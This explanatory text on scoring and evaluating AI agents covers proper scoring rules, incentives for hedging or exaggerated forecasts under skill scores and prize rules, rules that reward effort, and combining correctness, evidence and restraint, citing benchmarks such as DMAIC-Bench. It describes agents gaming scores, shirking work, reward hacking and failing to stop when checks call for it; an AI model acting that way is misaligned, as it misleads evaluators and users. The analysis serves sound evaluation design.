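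Two proper rules can still rank the same forecasters differently. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, for which one forecaster says 90% and another says 51%. The second has the better expected Brier score, because 51% is slightly closer to 70%. The first has the better expected score under the spherical rule, which is also proper (0.73 to 0.71, where higher is better).

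An evaluator can choose between proper rules based on the decisions that depend on the forecast. Suppose a team blocks a software change whenever the stated probability of a defect is above some threshold *t*. The evaluator can deduct 1 − *t* points from the agent's score if the team approves a defective change based on its forecast, and *t* points if the team blocks a sound one. An agent that believes the probability of a defect is *p* expects to lose *p*(1 − *t*) points by reporting a probability below the threshold and (1 − *p*)*t* by reporting one above it. The first loss is smaller exactly when *p* is below *t*, so reporting *p* honestly always minimizes the expected loss.

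*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) presents a theorem by Schervish that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the penalties for wrong decisions at each probability threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. A team that worries more about missed defects than about delays could give thresholds below 20% five times the weight of the others. When a change proves defective, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 5% 1.4 times as heavily as a forecast of 20%. The new weights raise that ratio to about 3, and an agent still gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

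### Which difficulty corrections keep a score proper?

As with ForecastBench's adjustment, subtracting an amount that the agent's report can't affect keeps the Brier score proper, even if the amount depends on the outcome. But a human reviewer's score isn't safe to subtract if the reviewer reads the agent's forecast before making their own, because the agent can then influence that score.

Multiplying the score by a positive weight fixed in advance is also safe. If hard cases count three times as much as routine ones, the expected score of every possible report on a hard case triples, so the same report is still best. The weight can depend on anything the evaluator knows before the outcome, such as the size of a software change, but not on the agent's own forecast.

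A weight that depends on the outcome changes the best report. Suppose errors count double when the event happens. The expected score is then

2*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*².

Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives (1 − *p*)*r* = 2*p*(1 − *r*), so the best report is

*r* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

If errors count *w* times as much when an event happens, the best report for an event with probability *p* is *wp*/(1 − *p* + *wp*). For a 20% event with *w* = 2, the best report is 33%.

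| True probability | Best report if errors on events count double | Best report if they count ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |

Any weight that varies with the outcome makes a proper score improper, a result that *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) credits to Gneiting and Ranjan. The extreme version is to score only the cases in which the event happened, which makes 100% the best report every time. For example, if a company examined its agent's forecasts only after software failures, an agent that predicted failure every time would look perfect.

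The threshold weights described above avoid the problem because they don't depend on the outcome. Evaluators have similar tools for forecasts of a quantity. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) describes weighted rules that emphasize chosen outcomes while remaining proper, and *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops a method for single-number forecasts.

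### Dividing by a reference's score

Weather forecasters often report a *skill score*, which for the Brier score is

1 − (forecaster's score / reference's score).

A skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a forecaster who only matches the reference. Unlike subtracting the reference's score, dividing by it can reward dishonest probabilities, because that score usually depends on the outcome and so gives some outcomes more weight than others.

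Suppose the reference forecast is always 20%, and an evaluator calculates the skill score for each forecast separately. The reference's Brier score is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Because the skill score divides by the reference's score, the forecaster's squared error counts 16 times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% gets the best expected score by reporting about 6%.

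Murphy showed in 1973 that a skill score for individual forecasts may encourage a lot of this *hedging*, which means reporting something other than one's belief. Hedging is usually modest if the evaluator averages both sets of Brier scores before dividing, and it shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. Murphy considered this collective version approximately proper for 100 or more forecasts. For example, if a forecaster considers each of ten independent events 50% likely, the best report under this version is 45%. With 100 events, it is 49.6%.

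The score stays proper if its denominator is a constant. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the evaluator can calculate the denominator from a long-term frequency estimated on other data. Using the frequency in the sample itself makes the score improper, except in the limit of a large sample.

Merkle and colleagues tried standardized scores, which divide by the spread of the group's scores on each question, but these have the same weakness. Suppose three other people forecast 10%, 20% and 30%. Their Brier scores are about four times as spread out if the event happens as if it doesn't, so dividing by the spread makes errors count only about a quarter as much when it happens. Someone who believes the probability is 20% would therefore get the best expected score by reporting about 6%.

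Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a proper score that averages over separate forecasts can't give all unskilled forecasters the same result, so a skill score of zero can't represent every forecaster without skill. If 10% of software changes are defective, an agent that always says 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and one that always says 50% gets 0.25, although neither has looked at the changes. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest asking whether a forecaster beats the best expected score possible without skill, which in this example means scoring below 0.09.

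### Why do prizes for first place reward exaggeration?

A proper rule gives the best *expected* score to an honest report, but someone competing for a single prize only wants to finish first. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who put an event's probability at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 20% likely. By reporting anything above 90%, they would instead win if it does happen, which they consider 80% likely.

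*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) finds that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward zero or one. Sometimes they also benefit from being different. In another example from Witkowski and colleagues, three people estimate a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly report 0.5, each has a one-third chance of winning. If one of them instead reports slightly less than 0.5, that person wins almost half the time.

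People do compete this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, told the company how the winning entry came about. It started from a model of the games and a model of what competitors would submit, and the winner then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. A developer who enters several versions of an agent on a leaderboard and advertises only the best has a similar reason to make some of them bold. (Metaculus's prize rule, which squares totals, also rewards risk in short contests.)

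Witkowski and colleagues prove that no prize rule without randomness can make honesty strictly best in every situation. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some changes in a report can't affect who wins. Their solution is a lottery. With *n* forecasters, each scored by one minus the Brier score, a forecaster's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average of the others' scores).

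The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to one. Since a forecaster's report affects only their own score in this formula, they are most likely to win when they report honestly. In the 80% and 90% example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if they report honestly and 49.4% if they claim 95%.

The subtraction comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which used it to set payments. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also produce chances that add up to one, but forecasters would no longer do best by reporting what they believe. Most forecasters score badly when the unlikely outcome occurs, so the sum is smaller and the same score gives a larger chance. The forecaster who believes 80% would therefore do best to report about 72%.

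The lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the most accurate forecaster. On a single event, each forecaster's chance of winning is at most 2/*n*, so in a field of ten, a forecaster who is certain and right wins at most 20% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that with two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, any rule that sometimes picks the more accurate forecaster more often than the lottery does must either encourage misreporting or sometimes favor the less accurate forecaster.

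One proposal for contests with many events is to hold a lottery on each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows, but it can take a great many events to get close. Suppose one forecaster knows the exact probability of every event, always 50%, and a rival is always ten percentage points off. The better forecaster wins each lottery 50.5% of the time and needs about 27,000 events for a 95% chance of the prize. If both forecasters reported honestly, giving the prize to the one with the better average Brier score would take about 270 events for the same chance.

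This version also requires that learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which is doubtful for questions about the same election or software project. An evaluator who doesn't need a single winner can avoid the lottery by paying each forecaster according to their own proper score, or by training each agent on its own score.

### Honest reports without much work

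An agent can report honest probabilities without doing careful work. If half of all software changes of a certain kind have a defect, an agent can honestly report a 50% chance of a defect every time without opening the code. Something similar happened in Moon's experiments, where a model learned to report a 29% chance of being right on nearly every answer.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the proper rule that gives the largest reward for finding out more. In their model, everyone knows the *prior*, the probability before any work. The agent can either report the prior or put in effort, learn something, and report an updated probability. The best rule maximizes

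expected score with effort − expected score without effort,

and every score must lie between 0 and 1. Without that limit, multiplying all the scores by 100 would make any rule look 100 times better.

Suppose a review moves the agent's probability of a defect from 50% to either 30% or 70%, with equal chances. If the agent is scored by one minus the Brier score, its expected score rises from 0.75 to 0.79, a gain of 0.04. Under a cruder rule, where the agent scores 1 for being on the right side of 50% and 0 for being on the wrong side, its expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.70, five times the gain for the same work.

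Li and colleagues prove that with a single yes-or-no question, the best rule has this form, with the dividing line at the prior. They call it V-shaped because the honest agent's expected score, graphed against its probability, is lowest at the prior and rises on both sides. The rule puts all the weight on one of the thresholds described earlier. If 10% of changes have a defect, the scores are as follows.

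| Agent's report | Change has a defect | Change has no defect |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 1 | 0.44 |
| Below 10% | 0 | 0.56 |

Under this rule, an agent that knows only the prior expects a score of 0.5 whichever side it picks, so it gains nothing by always predicting "no defect", even though that would be right 90% of the time. Suppose a review finds warning signs in a fifth of changes, and the probability of a defect is 40% for those changes and 2.5% for the rest. Reviewing then raises the expected score by about 0.067, three times as much as under the Brier score.

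The V-shaped rule rewards effort but not precision, since an agent that believes 40% does equally well by reporting 90%. Adding a small share of the Brier score fixes this. In the 50% example, a mixture of nine parts V-shaped rule and one part Brier score makes honest reporting strictly best and still gives a gain of 0.184.

An evaluator can use an approximate prior. Li and colleagues show that an error of *e* in the prior reduces the gain by at most 3*e*, so an error of one percentage point reduces it by at most 0.03. That is small compared with a gain of 0.20 but nearly half of a gain of 0.067. If the prior is unknown, the Brier score is a reasonable choice, because no other rule designed without knowledge of the prior can guarantee more than 32 times the gain that the Brier score guarantees.

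Easy cases can still reward an agent for doing no work if the evaluator uses the same prior for every case. For example, an agent may see from the title that a change affects only documentation and has a 1% risk of a defect. Under the rule in the table, its expected score for reporting "below 10%" would be 0.55, a gain of 0.05 without any review. The evaluator must therefore base the prior for each case on everything the agent can see before it starts work.

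### Why can averaging separate scores weaken the reward?

A review often covers many questions. Suppose an agent reads a software change once and then answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, each with a prior of 50%. Reading the change carefully gives the agent a 10% chance of learning the answer to each question, independently of the others.

If the evaluator marks each answer right or wrong and averages the marks, a careless reader expects to score 0.50 and a careful one 0.55. The difference is small because the careful reader usually learns one answer or none, and knowing one answer while guessing nine raises the average only slightly.

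Li and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose one question and scoring it only on that question. A careful reader has a 65% chance of learning at least one answer, and choosing that question earns a full point. The gain from careful reading rises from 0.05 to 0.33, and the difference grows with the number of questions.

| Questions | Chance of learning each answer | Gain with the average score | Gain if the agent picks one question |
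|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.32 |

When an agent can pick its question, the V-shaped rule removes most of the benefit of picking an easy one. If the prior for "yes" is 99%, an agent that is certain of "yes" gains only 0.005 over an uninformed agent, while one that is certain of "no" gains 0.5. Li and colleagues developed the idea for students who review each other's assignments, where it rewards a student for spotting a mistake that few others make.

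A rule of this kind provably always achieves at least an eighth of the largest possible gain, even if the questions have unequal priors or related answers. It is best suited to rewarding effort. It ignores most of the evidence about skill, so an agent that learned eight answers scores no better than one that learned a single answer.

The model also assumes that one decision to read carefully improves every answer. An agent that can investigate each question separately would have a reason to stop once it was sure of one. (Effort can also move away from qualities that nobody scores, which the next section takes up.)

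### Rewarding work on several tasks

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) models an agent that chooses separately whether to work on each task. Every task is a yes-or-no question with a 50% prior. Working on it costs the agent *c* and reveals the answer with probability *q*; otherwise the agent learns nothing. The lowest payments that make work on a single task worthwhile are 2*c*/*q* for a right answer, *c*/*q* for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. An agent that doesn't work then expects *c*/*q* whether it guesses or says "I don't know", and working raises its expected payment by *c*, exactly enough to cover the cost.

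With many tasks, the sum of these payments can be wasteful. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and working on each one takes 1 point of effort and has a 10% chance of revealing the answer. The break-even payments are 20, 10 and 0, so an evaluator might offer 22, 11 and 0 to make work clearly worthwhile. An agent that does no work and says "I don't know" every time gets 1,100 points, while one that works on every task averages 1,210. The evaluator must be ready to award up to 2,200 points, although totals near that will practically never occur.

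A *truncated* rule removes the unused range. In this example, the evaluator could treat any total below 700 as 700 and any total above 1,500 as 1,500, then subtract 700, so that payments run from 0 to 800. The hard-working agent still averages 110 points more than the lazy one, but that gap is now about 14% of the largest payment instead of 5%. The limits have almost no effect on incentives because even an agent that guesses on every task has a standard deviation of only 110 points around 1,100.

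Truncation works when totals stay close to their average. It works badly when there are few tasks and success is rare, so Hartline and colleagues use a *threshold* rule in those cases. The agent scores 1 for answering a set number of tasks correctly, but any wrong answer reduces the score to 0. Each answer missing from the target number halves the score, which is what the agent would average by guessing the missing answers.

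Suppose an agent has five hard tasks, again with a 10% chance of success on each, and needs one correct answer. It scores 1 for at least one right answer and no mistakes, 0.5 for "I don't know" on everything, and 0 for any mistake. If the agent plans to work on all five, the fifth task adds

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.033

to its expected score, because it matters only if the other four fail. The agent will therefore work on all five if each costs less than 0.033. Splitting the same maximum payment into five separate scores would motivate work only up to a cost of 0.01 per task.

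An agent that does the tasks one at a time would stop after its first success. Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of the two kinds of rule remains approximately optimal even then. "Approximately" allows for a large gap, though. For agents that choose all their work in advance, the proof guarantees only 1/1,091 of the best possible value. In another result, a truncated rule does at least as well as the best rule if the truncated rule's maximum payment is 11 times as large. The proofs explain why each design works, but they don't show that either performs well in practice.

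### Do trained models meet the assumptions?

Both papers on effort prove theorems about an ideal agent and were written with students in mind. This agent understands the rule, knows its chances and how much effort its work takes, and chooses whatever gives the highest expected score after subtracting that effort. A model that only reads the rule in its prompt often doesn't behave like this. In the experiments by Zong and colleagues, multiplying the penalty for mistakes by 100 barely changed what GPT-5 mini did.

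Training is a better match, because it doesn't require the model to understand the rule. But if an agent never runs the tests before judging a software change, it can't learn from any scoring rule that running them would improve its score. The developer would first have to get the agent to run them sometimes, for example through instructions or demonstrations.

A model also doesn't get tired, and if the reward covers only the final answer, a longer investigation doesn't reduce it. Effort counts against the model only when the developer limits the agent's time or subtracts a penalty for each tool call, so the developer knows exactly what the limit or penalty is. In the five-task example, a penalty of 0.05 per task would make it not worth working on all of them.

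Evaluators can measure the other quantities more easily for agents than for students, because they can run copies of an agent with and without its tools to see how much the work improves its probabilities. But the measurements may not fit the simple model of Hartline and colleagues. Test results usually raise or lower the probability of a defect without proving whether there is one, and an agent that misunderstands one file may make related mistakes on many tasks.

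Limiting the size of the reward makes sense for a teacher with 100 marks to award, but a developer can multiply a training reward by any number. In training, the size of the reward for work matters less than how clearly it stands out from chance. In the example where a review moves the probability from 50% to 30% or 70%, the V-shaped rule gives a working agent an average gain of 0.20 over a guessing agent, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.68. Under the Brier score, the gain is 0.04 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. The V-shaped rule's gain is five times as large, but only about 1.4 times as large relative to chance. A developer could test whether that advantage holds in practice by training one copy of an agent on each rule, with the same penalty for tool calls, and comparing how often the two copies check their work.

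## How should several attributes be measured and combined?

An agent that states honest probabilities can still ignore a failed test, continue after a check shows it should stop, or spend an hour on a change that a person could review in a minute. A score for correctness or probabilities alone misses these faults. The table lists six attributes that an evaluator can score separately and shows how an agent can do well on each without good judgment.

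| Attribute | One way to measure it | Shortcut to a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of decisions that are right | Take easy cases |
| Calibration | Gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen | State the average rate every time |
| Discrimination | Difference in how often events happen after high and low forecasts | Tell kinds of case apart, but not cases of the same kind |
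| Use of evidence | Share of conclusions that a test or source supports | Draw few conclusions |
| Restraint | Share of cases on which the agent stops when it should | Stop every time |
| Cost | Time, tokens or money per assigned case | Give up early |

Most of these shortcuts lower the agent's score on another attribute. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of agent software and language model on tasks such as writing reports and code. The combination that used the fewest tokens had the third-lowest score for its work.

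A measure of restraint should also penalize stopping too soon. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 projects in industrial quality control, where an early calculation can show that a later analysis would be invalid. An agent that always continued would be right on 248 of the 300 decisions, or 83%. The benchmark therefore includes 40 decision points with matched sets of data, some of which call for continuing and others for stopping or changing course. At these points, the models were right 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. No model was right on every set of data at more than 7 of the 40 points.

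The result also depends on what counts as failing to stop. Peng and colleagues count any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent's report sets the result aside. In a sample that experts reviewed, agents were right by that measure on 17% of the decisions where they should have stopped or changed course. The experts judged what the reports claimed and put the figure at 50%. Their figure is more relevant to a buyer who acts only on the reports, while a buyer who pays for the computing may care about both.

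### The parts of a Brier score

Calibration and discrimination are both parts of the Brier score. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, start from a formula that Murphy published in 1973:

average Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

To use it, the evaluator groups forecasts by their stated probability. Let *d* be the share of all cases in which the event happened, *f* the probability stated in a group, and *g* the share of cases in that group in which the event happened. Then

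- uncertainty = *d*(1 − *d*)
- miscalibration = average of (*f* − *g*)²
- discrimination = average of (*g* − *d*)²

where each group counts in proportion to its number of forecasts. (Discrimination here describes an agent's forecasts. The discrimination parameter in item response theory describes a case.)

Suppose 1,000 software changes have the defect rates from the previous section's example, which are 40% for the 200 with warning signs and 2.5% for the other 800. The overall rate is 10%, so uncertainty is 0.09 for every agent that forecasts these changes.

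| Agent | States for the 200 | States for the 800 | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Alarmist | 55% | 5% | 0.0050 | 0.0225 | 0.0725 |
| Accurate | 40% | 2.5% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| Reversed | 2.5% | 40% | 0.1406 | 0.0225 | 0.2081 |

An evaluator who looked only at calibration would rate the constant agent as highly as the accurate one and above the alarmist, even though the constant agent doesn't show anyone which changes to inspect. Similarly, in the conclave example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster who gave every cardinal a 1% chance was perfectly calibrated but didn't show which cardinals were more likely to be elected.

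Discrimination alone is also a poor guide. The reversed agent separates the two groups as well as the accurate agent does, but a team that believed its probabilities would inspect the wrong changes. If the evaluator knows about the reversal, a simple program can fix it by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency. No such program can help the constant agent, because its forecasts contain no information to recover. Poor calibration is therefore often easier to repair than poor discrimination. Training can also improve an agent's Brier score yet leave it with almost no discrimination, as with the models in Moon's experiment that reported 29% for nearly every answer.

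How forecasts are grouped affects the results. If each forecast formed its own group, *g* would always be 0 or 1, and even random forecasts would seem to have perfect discrimination. Wider groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, reduce this problem but treat different forecasts as the same. Merkle and Hartman warn that the formula gives biased estimates in limited samples, so small differences between agents' components deserve little weight.

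Mixing different kinds of cases can also make an agent look more discerning than it is. Suppose half the changes are to documentation, with a 1% defect rate, and half are to payment software, with a 19% rate. An agent that predicts 1% for every documentation change and 19% for every payment change gets a discrimination score of 0.0081, although it hasn't distinguished between any two payment changes. The evaluator can remove this credit by calculating the components separately for each kind.

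Merkle and Hartman faced a harder version of this problem in a tournament with questions on elections, wars and financial markets. The share of questions on which "answer A" turned out to be right meant little, because it depended on the order in which someone listed the answers. They repeat the calculation for many ways of matching up answers across questions and average the results. Their method still needs every forecaster to forecast the same questions at the same times, so if an agent declines hard cases, the evaluator should obtain its provisional probabilities for them before comparing components.

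### Difficulty differs between attributes

The agents in *DMAIC-Bench* were much better at doing calculations than at acting on the results. On average, each of the 13 models carried out between 92% and 100% of the required analyses. In 272 decisions, an agent had correctly calculated a value showing that it should stop or change course, but it stopped or changed course in only 71 of them.

One project concerns inspectors who accept or reject circuit boards by eye. The company has rewritten its inspection criteria, and the agent must check whether the inspectors' decisions now agree with the correct answers. GPT-6 Astra correctly found that the agreement was still too low and wrote that the rewrite had failed. It then ran four more analyses that relied on the inspectors' decisions. The other 12 models also continued, so every model failed this case as a test of restraint, although the calculation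 is fairly easy.

Applying one difficulty estimate to every attribute can therefore be misleading. In this invented example, two agents each review a different kind of software change, and a human reviewer provides the reference judgments.

| | Short changes without tests | Long changes with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 90% | 60% |
| Reviewer gives enough evidence | 50% | 85% |
| Agent right | 92% | 65% |
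| Agent gives enough evidence | 60% | 80% |
| Agent's lead on correctness | +2 points | +5 points |
| Agent's lead on evidence | +10 points | −5 points |

Judgments about short changes are easier to get right but harder to support with evidence. If the evaluator measured difficulty by correctness alone, the agent with the short changes would seem to have easier work on both attributes, and the adjustment would lower its evidence score when it should raise it. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by subtracting the reviewer's result on each attribute from the agent's result on the same attribute.

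An attribute that appears to be one skill may combine several. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested models from three families on 1,040 planning questions of eight types. They then compared how well one, two, three or four abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues compared two ways in which abilities could combine. In a *compensatory* model, strength in one makes up for weakness in the other:

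P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability 1 + ability 2 − difficulty))).

In a *non-compensatory* model, the agent needs both:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability 1 − difficulty 1))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability 2 − difficulty 2))).

Suppose all the difficulties are zero, one agent has abilities of 3 and −1, and another has 1 and 1. Under the compensatory model, both have an 88% chance of being right. Under the non-compensatory one, the uneven agent's chance is 26% and the balanced agent's is 53%.

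The non-compensatory model with two abilities gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. It correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back for testing, compared with 84.7% for the single-ability model. A model in which the two abilities could compensate for each other did no better than the single-ability model.

Huang and colleagues call the first ability *operational reasoning*, which covers whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second, *structural enumeration*, covers whether a goal can be reached at all and what must happen on the way. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved operational reasoning but had little effect on structural enumeration. Questions about whether an action could ever become possible were easier than average on the operational reasoning scale but by far the hardest on the structural enumeration scale.

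A developer who saw only a rising planning score might conclude that the newer model was better at both abilities. But the evidence comes from one benchmark and doesn't cover the largest models, only those with up to 27 billion parameters. Including a second ability improved prediction only modestly. Accuracy was also close to zero on the questions that demanded most of the second ability, which makes it hard to tell whether that ability has improved. The study is good evidence that one score can hide two abilities, but weaker evidence that larger models are no better at the second.

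### What does each rule let an agent trade away?

Agent H scores 0.95 for correctness and 0.25 for use of evidence, while agent J scores 0.60 and 0.58. The final column shows how many points H would need to gain on correctness to offset each point lost on evidence, when the changes are small.

| Rule | Agent H | Agent J | Value of one point of evidence to H, in points of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
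| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.49 | 0.59 | 3.8 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.40 | 0.59 | 14.4 |
| Minimum | 0.25 | 0.58 | No gain is enough |

With the arithmetic mean, H can make up for each point lost on evidence with a point gained on correctness, however little evidence remains. The geometric mean (here, the square root of the product) treats equal percentage changes as equal, so a point matters more on the weaker attribute. The harmonic mean, which is the number of attributes divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalizes weakness more heavily. The minimum counts only the weaker attribute, so H would gain nothing from perfect correctness.

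A *gate* sets the whole score to zero if the agent breaks a condition. It suits conduct that no amount of good work should excuse, such as reading the answer key, but works less well for qualities that vary by degree. If the evidence score had to reach 0.50 to pass, an agent at 0.49 would get nothing, and one at 0.51 would have no reason to improve its evidence further. A false alarm would also remove an honest agent's entire score for the case.

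Keeney and Raiffa (1976), in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, explain when a weighted sum is justified for a decision-maker who faces uncertainty. The condition, called additive independence, requires that only the chances of each result on each attribute matter, not which results occur together. A buyer can test it by comparing two agents:

- On half of its cases, the first agent is right and gives good evidence. On the other half, it is wrong and gives none.
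- On half of its cases, the second agent is right but gives no evidence. On the other half, it is wrong but gives good evidence.

Both agents are right half the time and give good evidence half the time, so every weighted sum scores them equally. A buyer who can use only correct decisions that come with evidence would prefer the first agent, and shouldn't use a weighted sum. Keeney and Raiffa also describe formulas with an extra term for attributes that are worth more together, such as

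0.2 × correctness + 0.2 × evidence + 0.6 × correctness × evidence.

This gives H 0.38 and J 0.44. The weights should come from the buyer's answers to questions about such trade-offs. Asking only whether correctness is "more important" than evidence isn't enough, because the answer depends on the range of scores. Evidence may matter a great deal in general but deserve little weight when the agents being compared score 0.80 and 0.82 on it.

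The example also shows why a rule can give different results depending on whether the evaluator applies it before or after averaging. Both agents average 0.5 on each attribute, so taking the minimum of the averages gives both 0.5. Taking the minimum on each case and then averaging gives 0.5 to the agent whose good decisions come with evidence and 0 to the other.

Adjusting for difficulty by subtracting a reference's result can make scores zero or negative, and the geometric and harmonic means don't work properly on such scores. One solution is to estimate, for each attribute, how each agent would score on the same standard mix of cases, and then combine those estimates.

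Some ways of combining attributes also remove a proper scoring rule's incentive for honest reporting. Suppose an evaluator scores each case by the geometric mean of an evidence score and one minus the Brier score. The square root changes how the agent should weigh good and bad outcomes, so an agent that believes 70% would do best by reporting about 65%. With a weighted sum, the agent still does best by reporting the probability it believes, provided that the stated probability doesn't affect the other attributes.

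### A weighted sum in practice

DuMateBench uses a weighted sum. Its 200 tasks come from real users' sessions on DuMate, an agent platform. Each task has a checklist of requirements that a program can test, such as whether a file exists in the right format. A language model also judges the quality of the work against criteria that people have reviewed. The final score is

0.3 × checklist score + 0.7 × judged quality.

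One point of judged quality therefore counts as much as 2.3 checklist points. The table shows two agents that used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last column is a recalculation with equal weights.

| | Checklist | Judged quality | Final score | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.837 | 0.792 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| OpenCode | 0.872 | 0.772 | 0.802 | 0.822 |

OpenCode moves ahead once the checklist's weight exceeds about 36%. A reader who saw only the final scores might not realize that such a small change in weight reverses the two agents' order.

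An agent that scores highest on every attribute ranks first under any positive weights. DuMate's own agent scored highest on both attributes with three of the four language models tested. However, the tasks come from DuMate's own users, which may give its agent an advantage that no weighting would remove.

When attributes overlap, their true weights can also differ from the stated ones. About a third of the judge's criteria concern whether the work meets all the requirements, which the checklist also measures. If the judge's criteria all counted equally, requirements would make up roughly 54% of the final score instead of the 30% stated in the formula. Evaluators should check for overlaps before choosing weights.

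### A harmonic mean with penalties and a gate

*DMAIC-Bench* makes it harder to offset a weakness. The score for a project is

harmonic mean of four measures × (1 − misuse) × integrity gate.

The four measures are the share of required analyses the agent ran, the share of its analyses that were required, the accuracy of its numbers, and the share of its next-step decisions that were right. Misuse measures how far the agent violated the assumptions of its statistical methods. The gate is 0 if the agent used data it wasn't allowed to see and 1 otherwise.

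In the circuit-board project, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.333 for running only required analyses and 0.5 for its decisions. Its overall score, a harmonic mean, was 0.571, which is consistent with perfect scores on the other two measures and no misuse. The arithmetic mean of the four measures would be 0.71, the geometric mean 0.64 and the minimum 0.33. The harmonic mean therefore penalizes the unnecessary work more than the other two means would, but it still gives a fairly high score to a run that failed the project's main test of restraint.

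Peng and colleagues recalculated the ranking of the 13 models under 11 other formulas. Ten of these used the same measures differently, for example with an arithmetic mean or a larger misuse penalty. Each of the ten rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original, and no model moved more than two places. The eleventh formula scored only the decisions about what to do next. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the original, and at least one model moved three places. GPT-6 Astra came first under every formula.

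The ranking was stable partly because the models had similar weaknesses. All 13 got only 10% to 25% of the decisions right when they should have stopped or changed course. Unlike agent J, none had moderate scores throughout. Adding a more cautious model could make the ranking depend much more on the formula.

The test is also uninformative about the integrity gate, because no agent used forbidden data and removing the gate therefore couldn't change the ranking. Misuse had little influence too, since it was above zero in only 19% of runs and averaged 0.023. These results support the ranking of these 13 models, but they don't show that the formula would resist an agent that tried to exploit it.

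### Opportunities taken and opportunities offered

An evaluator can set the decisions in advance for a quality-control project, but not for research in which the agent chooses its own experiments. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, score such work from the agent's log. Most of their measures have the form

opportunities taken / opportunities offered.

For example, an experiment gives the agent an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. When evidence contradicts an idea, the agent has an opportunity to repair the idea or explain why it failed. A language model identifies statements and actions in the log, and a program checks that the model's quotations are exact. A statement earns credit only if the agent takes an action that tests it.

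Shi and colleagues report separate scores for use of evidence, experiments, revision of ideas and avoiding *reward hacking* (manipulating the evaluation), and don't combine them into a total. A measure with fewer than five opportunities doesn't count towards its score, so a single success can't produce a perfect result.

An agent can still raise some of these ratios by creating fewer of the cases they count. Suppose evidence contradicts ten of an agent's ideas and the agent repairs or explains six of them, for a score of 0.60. If it had never proposed the other four, it would have scored 1.00. An agent that prefers safe ideas could therefore score higher on revision without being better at it.

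Shi and colleagues measure the share of experiments that produce a conclusion, and they count every experiment, so an agent can't remove one from the total by making no prediction about it. In one run, the agent read and judged 30 of 62 experiments, or 48%. But if it had not run 20 of the other 32, its score would have been 71%.

That change might be an improvement, because unread experiments waste time. It might also mean that the agent had stopped exploring. On 9 of 10 tasks, the most successful run tested more new ideas in its second half than the least successful one did, so discouraging risky experiments could make the research worse.

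Claude Opus 5's results show how the amount an agent writes affects its scores. On one benchmark, it scored highest of six models for evidence (0.78) and lowest for experiments (0.08), and none of its 12 runs had enough contradicted ideas for a revision score. Shi and colleagues attribute this pattern to records that leave out the model's reasoning. Saying little lowers the experiment score, but the missing revision score doesn't count against the model. Shi and colleagues haven't tested agents that know the rules and try to exploit them.

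*DMAIC-Bench* avoids the problem by giving every model the same 300 decisions and counting any decision a model fails to reach as an error. When agents can't all be given the same decisions, an evaluator can publish the number of opportunities next to each ratio and compare how many opportunities the agents took when given the same task. These counts matter because an agent that resolves 12 of 20 contradictions may have done more useful work than one that resolves 5 of 5.

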